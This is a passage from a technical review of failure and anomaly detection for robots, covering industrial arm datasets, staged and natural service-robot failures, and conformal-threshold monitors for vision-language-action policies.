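The scores also depend on the data available. Mechanical signals helped MVT-Flow far more than electrical ones, and using both worked best. Raising the sampling rate from 10 to 50 readings a second improved detection, but raising it further to 500 made detection slightly worse. Detection also got worse when Brockmann and colleagues removed training runs. The full training set contains nearly three hours of recorded movement, and a factory would have to collect that much again for a new task.

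### Scoring a run before it ends

Each score in the table covers a complete run. MVT-Flow takes 13 milliseconds of computing time, but it starts only after the recording ends, so this figure is not a detection delay.

Brockmann and colleagues located anomalies within a run by calculating how strongly the score depends on the readings at each moment. In a run where the arm hit foam at about 8.4 seconds, the dependence peaked at that time. When the gripper lost the can, the peak came after the loss, because the missing weight mainly affected the movement that followed. The method helps engineers find the cause of a fault afterwards, but it requires the finished recording.

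*Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* (2024) gives an idea of how well MVT-Flow judges unfinished runs. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies, the false positive rate on one dataset was 2% for full-length recordings, 23% at half the maximum length, and 72% at a tenth. On another dataset, it was 28% at full length and 100% at a tenth. A version trained for early detection lowered the first dataset's rate at a tenth of the maximum length only from 72% to 64%. Part of the problem may be unavoidable, since no detector can find an anomaly that has not begun.

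Kang and colleagues adapted voraus-AD for monitoring during the run by cutting the recordings into overlapping windows. Each window covered 1.5 seconds at 100 readings a second, and a new one started every half second. They also reduced the input to 12 torque signals, because cheap robots have few sensors and little computing power. MVT-Flow's mean AUROC on this data was 0.843, while their detector, an autoencoder that contains a flow, reached 0.892. The difference was larger on collisions, where their detector scored 0.874 and MVT-Flow scored 0.677.

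Kang and colleagues stress that their detector needs less than a millisecond per window. In the timing test, which used 50 readings a second, it took 0.86 milliseconds and MVT-Flow took 1.15. But the three-second windows started a second apart, so up to a second could pass before any detector evaluated the readings from a collision. Compared with that delay, the 0.29-millisecond difference between the two detectors doesn't matter in practice.

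The AUROC values do not measure the delay either, because Kang and colleagues scored each run by its most anomalous window, wherever it occurred. A run with a collision at eight seconds would count as well ranked even if its highest score came from a harmless irregularity at two seconds, or from a window long after the impact.

### More signals can make a detector worse

The mean AUROC of Kang and colleagues' detector fell from 0.892 with a subset of the signals to 0.773 with all 130. MVT-Flow's score rose to 0.918 with all the signals, close to its original score, so it still scores higher when the full data are available.

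Restricting the signals can also make faults harder to detect. The new detector scored 0.759 on miscommutation, the wrongly calibrated motor, when it used torque alone, and 0.987 when it used the motor currents instead. Kang and colleagues interpret the low score as a sign that the detector correctly ignores faults unrelated to torque, but the robot's owner would still have a missed fault.

*FactoryNet* reports the best result so far. It trained a small network to predict the measured torque from the commanded motion and used the prediction error as the anomaly score. With 24 signals, this reached a mean of 0.948, just above MVT-Flow. When the same network predicted the joints' positions and speeds instead, the mean was 0.613, because the controller keeps the arm on its path even when something pushes against it or weighs it down.

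*FactoryNet* compares several combinations of signals on the same test runs and reports that torque prediction performed best. Choosing the best combination this way tends to overstate its performance slightly, and torque prediction leads MVT-Flow by only 1.2 points. The paper acknowledges that a different combination might work better on other machines.

### Three tasks with contact

In voraus-AD, the arm mostly moves through free space. Many industrial tasks involve pressing, turning or rubbing, which produce much more variable forces. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, by Grambow, Fenner and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPK, tests one method on three such tasks.

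In the cabling task, a robot picks up a plug and pushes it onto a connector on an electric stove. It runs on a policy learned from demonstrations, and the team reused those demonstrations to train the detector. In the screwing task, a robot follows programmed positions to fasten parts of a battery housing. In the polishing task, it presses sandpaper against an aluminium casting with a controlled force. Cabling had 20 normal and 50 anomalous runs, which lasted 43 seconds on average. Screwing had 140 normal and 40 anomalous runs, averaging 17 seconds, and polishing had 30 normal and 50 anomalous runs, averaging 39 seconds.

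The team trained a separate variational autoencoder for each task. Its input was the position, speed and force at the tool and, for the cabling task, the gripper's position. The detector works on short windows that move forward one reading at a time, so, unlike MVT-Flow, it can raise an alarm during the run.

Grambow and colleagues set the thresholds without any faulty runs by using the autoencoder to reconstruct normal runs left out of training. Each signal's threshold is its largest average error in any window of these runs. An alarm is triggered when the error for any signal exceeds its threshold, so the runs used to set the thresholds raise no alarms. But one unusual window can raise a threshold enough to hide real faults, and a small set of runs may leave it so low that later normal variation causes false alarms.

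For each fault, the table shows the AUROC, the F1 score at the team's thresholds, and the best F1 score any threshold could have achieved. The F1 scores count windows, not runs.

| Task | Fault | AUROC | F1 at the chosen thresholds | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Push against the robot's wrist | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Cabling | Misaligned plug | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Cabling | Displaced workpiece | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
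| Cabling | Connector of the wrong size | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Cabling | Missing plug or wrong object | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Screwing | Missing screw | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Screwing | Blocked hole | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Screwing | Screwdriver beside the hole | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Screwing | Hole without a thread | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Polishing | Push against the robot's wrist | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
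| Polishing | Rough surface | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Part displaced by under 3 cm | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Polishing | Rigid obstacle | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Four of the five cabling faults have an AUROC of at least 0.98, but their F1 scores at the thresholds derived from normal runs range from 0.54 to 0.89. The clearest case is the push against the wrist, which the detector separates almost perfectly from normal operation. A well-placed threshold would give an F1 of 0.99, but the derived thresholds give 0.54.

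Access to faulty runs would not have solved this. Grambow and colleagues also tuned one threshold per task on all the recorded faults together. This gave a lower F1 score than their own method for seven of the nine cabling and screwing faults. Each fault has a different best threshold, and an operator cannot know in advance which fault will occur. When the team ran the detector live, small changes in the robot's starting position also caused false alarms.

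Some of the F1 scores are misleadingly high. The missing-screw anomaly has an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, but the highest F1 score in the screwing task. This is probably because the screw is missing from early on, so most of the run counts as anomalous and almost any alarm is correct. If 87% of the windows are anomalous, a detector that flags every window gets an F1 of 0.93. This may explain why the wrong-sandpaper anomaly has an F1 of 0.93 despite an AUROC of 0.14.

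### When the operator marked the fault

An operator marked the moment each anomaly occurred, which should make it possible to measure the detection delay. Grambow and colleagues measured the time from this mark to the first window the detector flagged. The averages range from 0 to 182 milliseconds, but many of them are hard to believe.

The average detection delay for the push during cabling was 3 milliseconds. The sensors deliver a reading every 2 milliseconds, and no person can mark an event that precisely. Grambow and colleagues suspect that false alarms shortened some of the delays, because a detector already raising alarms seems to respond at once. The delay was zero for the missing plug and the missing screw, which they attribute to operators marking the fault before it happened. It was also zero for three polishing faults, although the detector ranked them below normal operation and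 so can hardly have found them.

The longer delays are more plausible, such as 180 milliseconds for the displaced workpiece and 182 milliseconds for a push during polishing. An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel about 9 centimetres in that time. These delays are still optimistic for a working monitor, because the team measured them with thresholds tuned to each fault.

### How normal variation hides faults

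Grambow and colleagues attribute the failures in polishing to the forces of normal operation. The variance of the force was about 3 in normal cabling runs and 28 in normal polishing runs, which gives standard deviations of about 1.7 and 5.3 newtons. An extra 5 newtons would therefore be unusual in cabling, at nearly three standard deviations, but common in polishing, at less than one. These variances are averages over complete runs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a push that stands out in cabling can be hard to detect in polishing.

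When the surface being polished was rough or the part was displaced, the range and variance of the force were the same as in normal runs, to the nearest whole number. A better model of the force signal might not help much in detecting these faults, but a camera could probably show that the part had moved.

Adding normal runs does not always improve detection. In the cabling task, the AUROC was 0.73 with two demonstrations, 0.85 with five and 0.86 with ten, but fell to 0.78 with fifteen or twenty. Grambow and colleagues suggest that some demonstrations were of lower quality, and that the additional ones increased the variation the detector accepts as normal.

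Longer windows greatly improved detection of the displaced workpiece, the hardest cabling fault to detect. The AUROC was 0.78 with windows of 500 readings (one second) and below 0.4 with shorter ones. But a longer window gives a brief disturbance less weight in the average error, so the best length for detecting a displaced workpiece may be a poor one for detecting a sudden knock.

Grambow and colleagues propose taking the stage of the task into account, because forces vary more during contact than in free movement. The detector in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) already does something similar by relating the expected force to the position of the robot's hand. It learned from only three demonstrations and three successful robot runs. While the robot tensioned a spring, the force varied more in normal operation, and the detector was less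 sensitive to deviations.

Adjusting the threshold for each phase keeps variation in one phase from hiding faults in another. But the detector still has to accept a wide range of forces during the contact phase, when a tool pressing too hard could damage a part or injure a hand.

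## How failures are collected and labelled on service and mobile robots

Service robots work in places such as homes and hospitals, where the room, the objects and the people differ from one run to the next. In a factory, guards and fixed procedures around the robot protect people. Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023) argue in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures* that a robot working among people is itself responsible for the safety of its actions, so it needs sensors that cover its surroundings.

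Joint signals miss much of what happens around the robot, so service robots need cameras as well. A microphone can pick up the sound of a falling object even when the robot's arm blocks the camera's view.

Contact is also harder to interpret. A robot that feeds someone or hands them a cup must exchange forces with them, so a force on the arm doesn't by itself indicate a fault. Sometimes the person's reaction is the best evidence of a failure. The *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) supplies data on people's faces, speech and posture during exercises with a robotic coach, labelled for whether the interaction broke down.

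### Volunteers who act out failures

For *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) recorded a two-armed PR2 robot feeding people with a spoon or fork. The 17 recorded signals are the sound level, three forces on the utensil, seven joint torques, and the positions of the utensil and the mouth.

The team identified twelve types of fault using fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted outcome to the events that could cause it. In some, the volunteer touched the robot, ate aggressively, knocked against the spoon, made a noise or hid their face. In others, a system fault made the spoon miss or collide, or the robot froze. The volunteers watched demonstration videos first but chose the timing and strength of their own actions, which adds some variety.

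The dataset has 1,555 runs from 24 people, but only 160 are anomalous, about 13 per fault type. These and 192 normal runs come from eight volunteers who ate yogurt from a silicone spoon. The other 1,203 runs are all normal and served as extra training data. In 428 of them, the person eating was an experimenter.

The team's detector, a recurrent variational autoencoder, reached an AUROC of 0.871. Each test used a person whose runs were not in the training data, to match use with a new person. The alarm threshold changes during a run. A second model learns from normal runs which anomaly score to expect in each state of the task, and the alarm sounds when the actual score exceeds the expected one by a fixed margin. At the same false positive rate, this changing threshold caught more anomalies than a constant one. However, the AUROC gives equal weight to dangerous anomalies, such as a spoon hitting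 someone's face, and harmless ones, such as a noise in the room.

*A Multimodal Handover Failure Detection Dataset and Baselines* (Thoduka, Hochgeschwender and colleagues, 2024) describes handover failures that 17 students familiar with robots deliberately caused. The team started from the goal of a handover, the safe transfer of an object, and listed the ways a person could prevent it. Whether the robot is giving or receiving, the person may fail to approach or may drop the object. The person may also fail to grasp the object when the robot gives it, or refuse to let go when the robot receives it. Before each run, the student was told either to cause one of these failures or to cooperate.

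Thoduka and colleagues recorded 589 runs with two robots and 22 kinds of object, including sponges, bowls and bottles. Of these runs, 156 succeeded and 433 failed, with 64 to 84 failures for each way of failing in each direction. The recordings contain video, joint signals and forces at the wrist. They found video important for recognising the failures, and force and gripper data improved the results further.

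Thoduka, Hochgeschwender and colleagues report in *Datasheet for the Handover Failure Detection Dataset* that the team discarded incorrect or incomplete runs during data collection. These may have included some natural failures, such as a student who was supposed to cooperate fumbling the object by accident.

### Spills, falling books and blocked cameras

Other datasets focus on what happens to objects. *FINO-Net* (Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the FAILURE dataset, which has 229 recordings of a Baxter robot at a table. The robot pushes, picks up, places and stacks objects, pours, and fills containers. A camera on its head records colour and depth, and a microphone on its torso records sound.

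The robot failed in 147 of the recordings. The causes include gripping at a bad angle, pouring from too high and underestimating how full a container was. The team probably provoked some of these errors, since a 64% failure rate would otherwise be unusually high.

Each recording has one label, success or failure, which depends on the goal. Dropping the object, hitting another one, knocking down a structure or spilling counts as a failure, while setting an object down slightly off target counts as a success. The 2023 paper extended the dataset to 324 recordings and added labels for the type of failure: 77 collisions, 28 overturned objects, 25 overflows, 22 misses and 20 spills.

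The accompanying classifier trains on labelled successes and failures, unlike the detectors trained only on normal data. Its accuracy on the original data was 98.6%, or about one error in 70 test recordings. On the extended data, its F1 score was 0.87. The gap is a reason to distrust a near-perfect result on 70 recordings, although it doesn't measure the drop in performance precisely because the measures and test recordings differ. Combining the sensors clearly helped, as colour images alone gave an F1 score of 0.76 and sound alone 0.66, compared with 0.87 for colour, depth and sound together.

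This classifier uses eight pairs of images, four from the robot's approach and four from its retreat, along with sound from the run. Because it needs the retreat images, it can only report a spill after it has happened.

*Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring* (Thoduka, Gall and Plöger, 2021) describes the Bookshelf dataset, in which a Toyota service robot places a book on a shelf. The dataset has 61 normal and 60 anomalous runs. In the anomalous runs, the book falls, other books get pushed about, something covers the camera, or something knocks the robot. Thoduka and colleagues counted a covered camera as an anomaly even when the robot placed the book successfully, because it might point to another problem. An anomaly label therefore does not necessarily mean that the task failed.

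*COFFAIL* (Mitrevski and Salunke, 2026) contains recordings of a two-armed robot preparing coffee in a kitchen. The robot uses seven skills, including picking up a cup, pouring and stirring. There are 79 successful runs and 48 anomalous runs, and the anomalies include missing objects, blocked cameras, collisions and failed movements. The labels give the start and end of each anomaly, with a written comment. For safety, the robot poured small noodles instead of liquid. Spilled noodles presumably look and sound different from spilled coffee.

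### Cameras that move with the robot

Research on anomalies in video mostly uses surveillance footage, in which a fixed camera films a fixed scene. The Bookshelf robot carries its camera on its head, so the whole picture shifts whenever the camera moves. A detector that reacted to any unusual motion would fail to distinguish the robot's own movement from a falling book.

Thoduka and colleagues trained a neural network on normal runs to predict how each part of the camera image will move, and used its prediction error as the anomaly score. The robot's joint positions also indicate how the camera should be moving. If the image shift differs from this expected motion by more than it ever did in training, the detector assigns the maximum score. This check and a similar one for the robot's arm raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.804.

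The method missed anomalies without movement, such as a book that nearly fell out of the gripper, and raised false alarms when the robot released the book. Nobody walks through the background in any recording, and Thoduka and colleagues expect such movement to make prediction harder.

Mobility plays a small part even in these datasets. The Bookshelf task is arm work at one shelf, and in COFFAIL a person positioned the robot's wheeled base by hand before each run and it then stayed still. Driving and flying robots can also lose track of their position, skid or hit obstacles at speed. Testing detectors for these failures requires recordings of whole journeys, with labels for events that may develop over many metres. Thoduka and colleagues mention a detector for a warehouse patrol vehicle that reconstructs the camera image while taking the driving commands into account. This lets it distinguish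 commanded turns from unexpected ones, but results from tasks at shelves and kitchen tables can't show how well it works.

### Failures that happened by themselves

The cup-handover dataset of Ribeiro and colleagues is the main exception to staging. Six participants each did the task twelve times, giving 72 recordings, and the team kept the 17 failures that occurred naturally. In one, the person held the cup in a slightly different place than the robot expected, so the grasp failed and the cup fell. An actor told to drop the cup would simply let go of it, without the position error that caused this failure.

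Thoduka and colleagues point out that natural failures are often too rare to collect, but they are fairly common in experimental handovers. Of Ribeiro's 72 handovers, 17 (24%) failed. In *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020), 18% failed, most often because the robot could not grasp the object. Even at a rate of 24%, matching the 433 staged handover failures would take about 1,800 runs, three times as many as the staged dataset needed. Researchers also could not control the mix of failure types, and a rare type might never appear.

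Recordings of natural failures can also be incomplete. When Ribeiro's robot reached its joint limits, it shut down, and the joint data ended before the video did. Another recording had lost all its joint data, and the team left it out of the evaluation.

### Labels for runs and labels for frames

The datasets also differ in what a label covers.

| Dataset | Runs | Anomalous or failed | How the failures arose | What a label covers |
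|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 1,555 | 160 | Acted by volunteers or staged by the team | Run |
| Handover | 589 | 433 | Acted by volunteers | Run, plus the person's action in each frame |
| FAILURE, extended | 324 | 173 | Errors in the robot's actions, probably some provoked | Run |
| Bookshelf | 121 | 60 | Falling books, blocked camera, disturbances | Frame |
| COFFAIL | 127 | 48 | Missing objects, blocked cameras, collisions | Start and end of the anomaly |
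| Cup handover | 72 | 17 | Natural | Clip of 32 frames, about two seconds |

A run label takes little work to assign and is usually clear. Unlike frame labels, however, run labels such as those in voraus-AD can't be used to check the timing of an alarm.

They also change how common anomalies appear to be. In the Bookshelf test set, 60 of the 67 runs (90%) are anomalous but only about 12% of the frames are, because an anomaly usually lasts a few seconds and the frames around it count as normal. Most of the normal frames therefore come from runs in which something went wrong, and the seven normal runs are far too few to estimate how often an owner would get a false alarm.

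Frame labels depend more on judgement than run labels do. One person labelled all the handover videos, and Thoduka and colleagues acknowledge that another might have placed the boundaries between actions elsewhere. Two people who independently labelled 50 runs of *RoboVAD* agreed perfectly on which runs contained an anomaly, but less well on which frames did. Some failures have no clear first frame. For example, when a person doesn't respond to the robot's outstretched hand, an annotator has to decide how long the delay must last before it counts as a failure.

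Some monitors can't use precise timing even when it is available. *ConditionNET* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the conditions before an action and the effect after it. In one demonstration, someone pulls the robot while it is pouring and causes a spill. The monitor has no expected state for the middle of the movement, so it reports the anomaly only once the pouring should have had its effect.

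### BotFails and its two sets of labels

None of the datasets in the table systematically separates harmless anomalies from real failures. Rolland and colleagues built BotFails to do this. A person remotely controlled a robot arm in ten tasks by moving a second arm, whose movements the robot copied. Six tasks are domestic: clearing away dishes, setting the table, making coffee, pouring it, sorting groceries, and sorting fruit and vegetables. Four are industrial: sorting screws, soldering, pressing buttons, and opening a hatch to measure a voltage.

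*BotFails* describes a dataset with 178 normal runs for training and 144 for testing. The recordings include video from several viewpoints, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction for the task. The anomalies, which Rolland and colleagues introduced deliberately, include clumsy handling, wrong steps and foreign objects. One set of frame labels marks every anomaly, and a second marks only those that amount to a failure. For example, a spilled cup is marked in both sets, but a stray object in view is marked only in the first.

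The detector, FIDeL (Failure Identification in Demonstration Learning), works in four steps:

1. It divides the normal demonstrations of a task at random into two halves. A ready-made image network describes each patch of each picture in the first half as a list of numbers. FIDeL stores the mean and standard deviation of these numbers for every patch and time step.
2. During a run, it compares the current picture with the stored ones from every time step. For each comparison it pairs up patches in the way that gives the smallest total difference, a technique called optimal transport. The smallest total over all time steps is the anomaly score.
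3. It compares each patch with an upper bound for normal operation. If enough patches exceed their bounds, it flags an anomaly.
4. It passes the flagged picture and a description of the task to the vision-language model, which decides whether the anomaly is a failure.

Comparing each picture with every time step of the demonstrations allows the robot to work faster or slower than it did in them, but makes some errors hard to find. If the robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each picture may still resemble some moment of a normal run. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

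The bound in the third step comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. FIDeL divides the second half of the demonstrations again. One part gives the average normal score μ for each patch and time step. The other part shows how far normal runs rise above that average, and a high quantile of their largest deviations gives the margin h. The bound is

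upper bound = μ + ρ · h,

where ρ adjusts the margin to how much the scores vary at that patch and moment. The method keeps the false positive rate below a chosen level, provided that new normal runs come from the same conditions as the demonstrations. A new lamp in the kitchen could be enough to break that assumption.

The guarantee is also weak with so little data. Most BotFails tasks have 20 demonstrations, so an even division leaves five runs for calculating h. If h is set by the largest deviation in those five, a sixth normal run has up to a one-in-six chance of exceeding the bound, because each of the six runs is equally likely to have the largest deviation. Five runs therefore cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in six, although the actual rate may be lower because FIDeL raises an alarm only when several patches exceed their bounds.

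### How much the filter helps

On BotFails, FIDeL's score alone had an AUROC of 0.705 against the anomaly labels, compared with 0.652 for the best competing method and 0.499, or chance level, for an autoencoder. AUROCs were higher on a second dataset, in which a robot soldered autonomously using a learned policy. FIDeL reached 0.867 on that dataset, and the next-best method reached 0.826.

The filter is meant to dismiss alarms for harmless anomalies, which count as false under the failure labels. Switching to those labels on the soldering data therefore raised the false positive rate of the first three steps by 23 percentage points. Rolland and colleagues report that with the filter, the system caught 85.8% of the failures at a false positive rate of 25.2%, apparently on the same data. In one soldering run they show in detail, the filter removed several false alarms but also dismissed a few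 frames that belonged to a failure.

The paper's main result, an accuracy 17.38 points above existing methods, compares the complete system with other systems, so it combines the benefits of the filter, a better anomaly score and better thresholds. Comparing the same detector's two error rates on the same frames, with and without the filter, would measure the filter's effect most clearly.

Rolland and colleagues report a weighted accuracy of 78.65% for FIDeL on BotFails, which by their formula is the share of all frames classified correctly. Going by the frame counts in *RoboVAD*, about two thirds of the test frames contain no anomaly of any kind, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on at least 67% of the frames. FIDeL does better, but it still flags a quarter of the harmless frames and would interrupt a robot constantly if every flag triggered a stop.

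The vision-language model used as a filter judges whether an anomaly threatens the task. It could therefore correctly label someone's hand near the soldering iron "harmless" if the hand doesn't disturb the work. A safety monitor would need different instructions for the model and a third set of labels, for hazards.

### What volunteers cannot show

Staging failures guarantees enough examples of each failure and lets researchers vary the robot, the person and the object separately. Thoduka and colleagues compare it to fault injection in software testing, where engineers cause an error on purpose to see whether the program handles it. Staged data leaves out failures that would require volunteers to do things researchers could not reasonably ask of them.

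The risk of injury is the most obvious limit on the failures researchers can stage with people. In the feeding study, volunteers deliberately brought their faces into contact with the spoon, but Park's team had set the robot's controller to push only gently. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), twelve blindfolded volunteers took objects from a robot after the researchers had asked them not to move too quickly or forcefully. Such precautions are right, but they exclude the hard impacts and sudden grabs that a safety monitor would most need to recognise. A detector may still react to these events, since they are even less like normal operation than the staged ones, but these data can't show whether it would react in time.

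The participants also differ from the intended users. The feeding volunteers were able-bodied and aged 19 to 35, and Park and colleagues asked them to keep their upper bodies still to imitate one form of limited mobility. Someone with a tremor or muscle spasms would move in ways absent from the training data, and the detector might treat that person's ordinary movements as anomalies. The handover dataset has the same problem. It came from a competition for healthcare robots, and Thoduka and colleagues mention that patients with cognitive or physical impairments may drop things, but the people who dropped objects in the dataset were robotics students and researchers.

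Inattention is difficult to act because a student told to "ignore the robot" knows that an arm is about to approach and is ready for it. Someone who is actually distracted may turn round at the wrong moment or snatch at a falling cup. People who have been asked for consent cannot be completely surprised, and frail or confused people may be unable to consent.

Long unsupervised operation is missing for more practical reasons. According to *RoboVAD*, FAILURE, Bookshelf, BotFails and the handover dataset together contain about 13 hours of recordings. A household robot working two hours a day would exceed that within a week. Rare faults, slow wear and the gradual rearrangement of a home have little time to appear in such short recordings.

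Supervision also cuts recordings short at the most informative moments, when a monitor working alone would have had to act. In the 2020 handover study, an observer pressed the safety stop in 5.7% of the trials, usually because the person had moved the object after the handover had begun. Nobody knows how many of those trials would have ended in a collision, because the observer had a duty not to wait and find out.

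Research ethics also limit what footage can be collected and published. The university's review board approved the feeding study. The handover project had no ethical review, but its participants gave consent on a form stating that the team could not guarantee to delete every copy of the data once it was public. Their faces are visible in the videos. Publishing similar footage of patients who spill food or drop their medicine would be much harder to justify.

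Thoduka and colleagues suggest simulating the whole person so that researchers can cause failures without anyone present. A robot can strike a simulated patient at any speed, but the simulation needs a model of how frail people move and react, and building that model would require recordings of them.

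## Failures made by learned robot policies

Learned policies fail on their own, so researchers can collect failures without staging them. They run a policy many times, in simulation or on a real arm, and mark each rollout as a success or a failure. A monitor then has to predict the failures from what the robot sensed and computed while it was moving.

Most of these benchmarks use vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A typical instruction from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, is to pick up the black bowl on the stove and place it on the plate. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) ran two VLAs 2,406 times each on altered versions of such tasks. π0 failed 860 times and OpenVLA 1,713 times, compared with 433 failures in the staged handover dataset.

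In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) also labelled the moment of each failure by having a vision-language model watch the videos. This model marked the earliest point at which the mistake became apparent or, if there was no such point, the point at which a person would have taken over.

### What the monitors read

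Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel, a monitor introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), measures how much the overlapping parts differ. If one plan moves the gripper left and the next moves it right, the policy is behaving erratically. A policy can also keep repeating the same mistake, such as closing the gripper beside a bowl, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), neither check needs recordings of failures.

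*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the policy's hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. A small network, trained on successful and failed rollouts, converts these numbers into a single failure score. The paper found that hidden states contain signs of success and failure that are common to different tasks, so one monitor could cover many tasks.

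SAFE labels every moment of a failed rollout as "failure". In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object that this mislabels much normal behaviour. For example, if a robot grasps a carrot correctly but then fails to place it in a bowl, the correct grasp is also labelled a failure. They instead train their detector to make its highest score in a failed rollout exceed its highest score in a successful one, regardless of when each occurs.

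FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines measures of how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. *VLA-Scope* (2026) notes that a policy may still succeed in changed conditions, so unfamiliarity alone would be a poor predictor of failure. FIPER uses no failure data, and its original tests covered only policies trained for a single task.

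FAIL-Detect also learns without failure data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compared several methods for scoring how far a policy's inputs and outputs depart from those of successful rollouts. The best methods averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so random guessing gives 50%.

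### A threshold from successful rollouts

Most of these monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction, the method that FIDeL used on BotFails. Suppose a monitor scores nine successful rollouts that played no part in its training, and their highest scores are

0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.55.

The operator accepts a false alarm on 20% of successful rollouts. If a tenth successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the ten. That score can exceed 0.38 only if it is one of the top two, which has a two-in-ten chance, so a threshold of 0.38 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 20%.

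In general, with n calibration rollouts and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, k would be 10, so nine rollouts are too few.

SAFE and several later monitors set the threshold at each moment of a rollout to the average score of successful rollouts at that moment, plus a margin. This allows for phases in which scores normally rise, but it works best if new rollouts proceed at a similar pace. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the threshold constant because changed conditions can make a robot faster or slower.

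The guarantee limits false alarms on successful rollouts but not the number of failures the monitor misses, so a monitor that produced random numbers would also satisfy it.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In the example, about 44% of all sets of nine rollouts would produce a threshold with an actual false positive rate above 20%. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated monitors on 14 different divisions of a simulated dataset, and one common conformal method met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of them, even on familiar tasks. Variation between calibration sets may explain this result, so it does not necessarily show that the guarantee failed.

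Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter procedure called Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only with 90% confidence that the false positive rate and the share of failures caught in time both meet their targets. The procedure requires failed rollouts as well as successful ones. For false positive targets of 15% or more, it found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases. In the other cases, the thresholds met both targets on familiar tasks.

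### When conditions change

As with FIDeL, the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because successful rollouts may then score higher than the ones used for calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the guarantee for its own conformal monitor can weaken more as the difference between the old and new distributions of policy errors grows. A change that doesn't affect the errors, such as starting farther from obstacles, does little harm. However, nobody installing a robot knows beforehand how large the difference will be.

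In tests by Podolinsky and colleagues on unfamiliar tasks, conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of cases, compared with 40–86% for Learn then Test. The Learn then Test figures exclude cases in which the method produced no threshold, so some of its advantage probably comes from skipping the hardest cases.

Rajaprakash and colleagues trained and calibrated SAFE on data from ordinary conditions, then tested it with clutter, new objects, different lighting or reworded instructions. They also built SAFECAST, a version of SAFE designed to handle such changes. They added distracting objects to the scene or paraphrased the instruction, ran the policy again, and used the new rollouts to train and calibrate it.

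The table gives F1 scores for predicting failure, averaged over accepted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the real robot running π0, both monitors scored worse than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule is useless in practice, but it scores well because more than half of the test rollouts failed. At an accepted false-alarm rate of 10%, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, which implies it caught roughly one failure in ten. A conformal threshold can miss this many failures without violating its guarantee.

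For this policy, adding the altered rollouts only to the calibration data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, while adding them only to the training data raised it to 0.58. Moving the threshold therefore helped little, which suggests that the monitor's scores separated failures from successes less well in the new conditions. Some of the gain from retraining may come from having more data, 76 rollouts instead of 44.

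Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee and may fail under changes it was not prepared for. Preparing it for more kinds of change does not necessarily help. When they pooled variations in lighting, tabletop colour and grammar, the monitor generally did worse than with distracting objects and paraphrases alone.

### Near-perfect in simulation, uncertain on a robot

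In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) wanted a monitor that detects failures and indicates what went wrong inside the policy. Because each hidden state mixes many quantities together, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a hidden state from a large set of features while using only a few at a time. They named a feature if it was active almost only when a particular fact was true, such as the gripper being near the bowl or about to close.

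The monitor records which named features are active, how long they have been active recently, and how often they switch on and off. A simple statistical model, trained on successful and failed rollouts, computes a failure score from this record. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the alarm can report that the policy selected the closing action too early.

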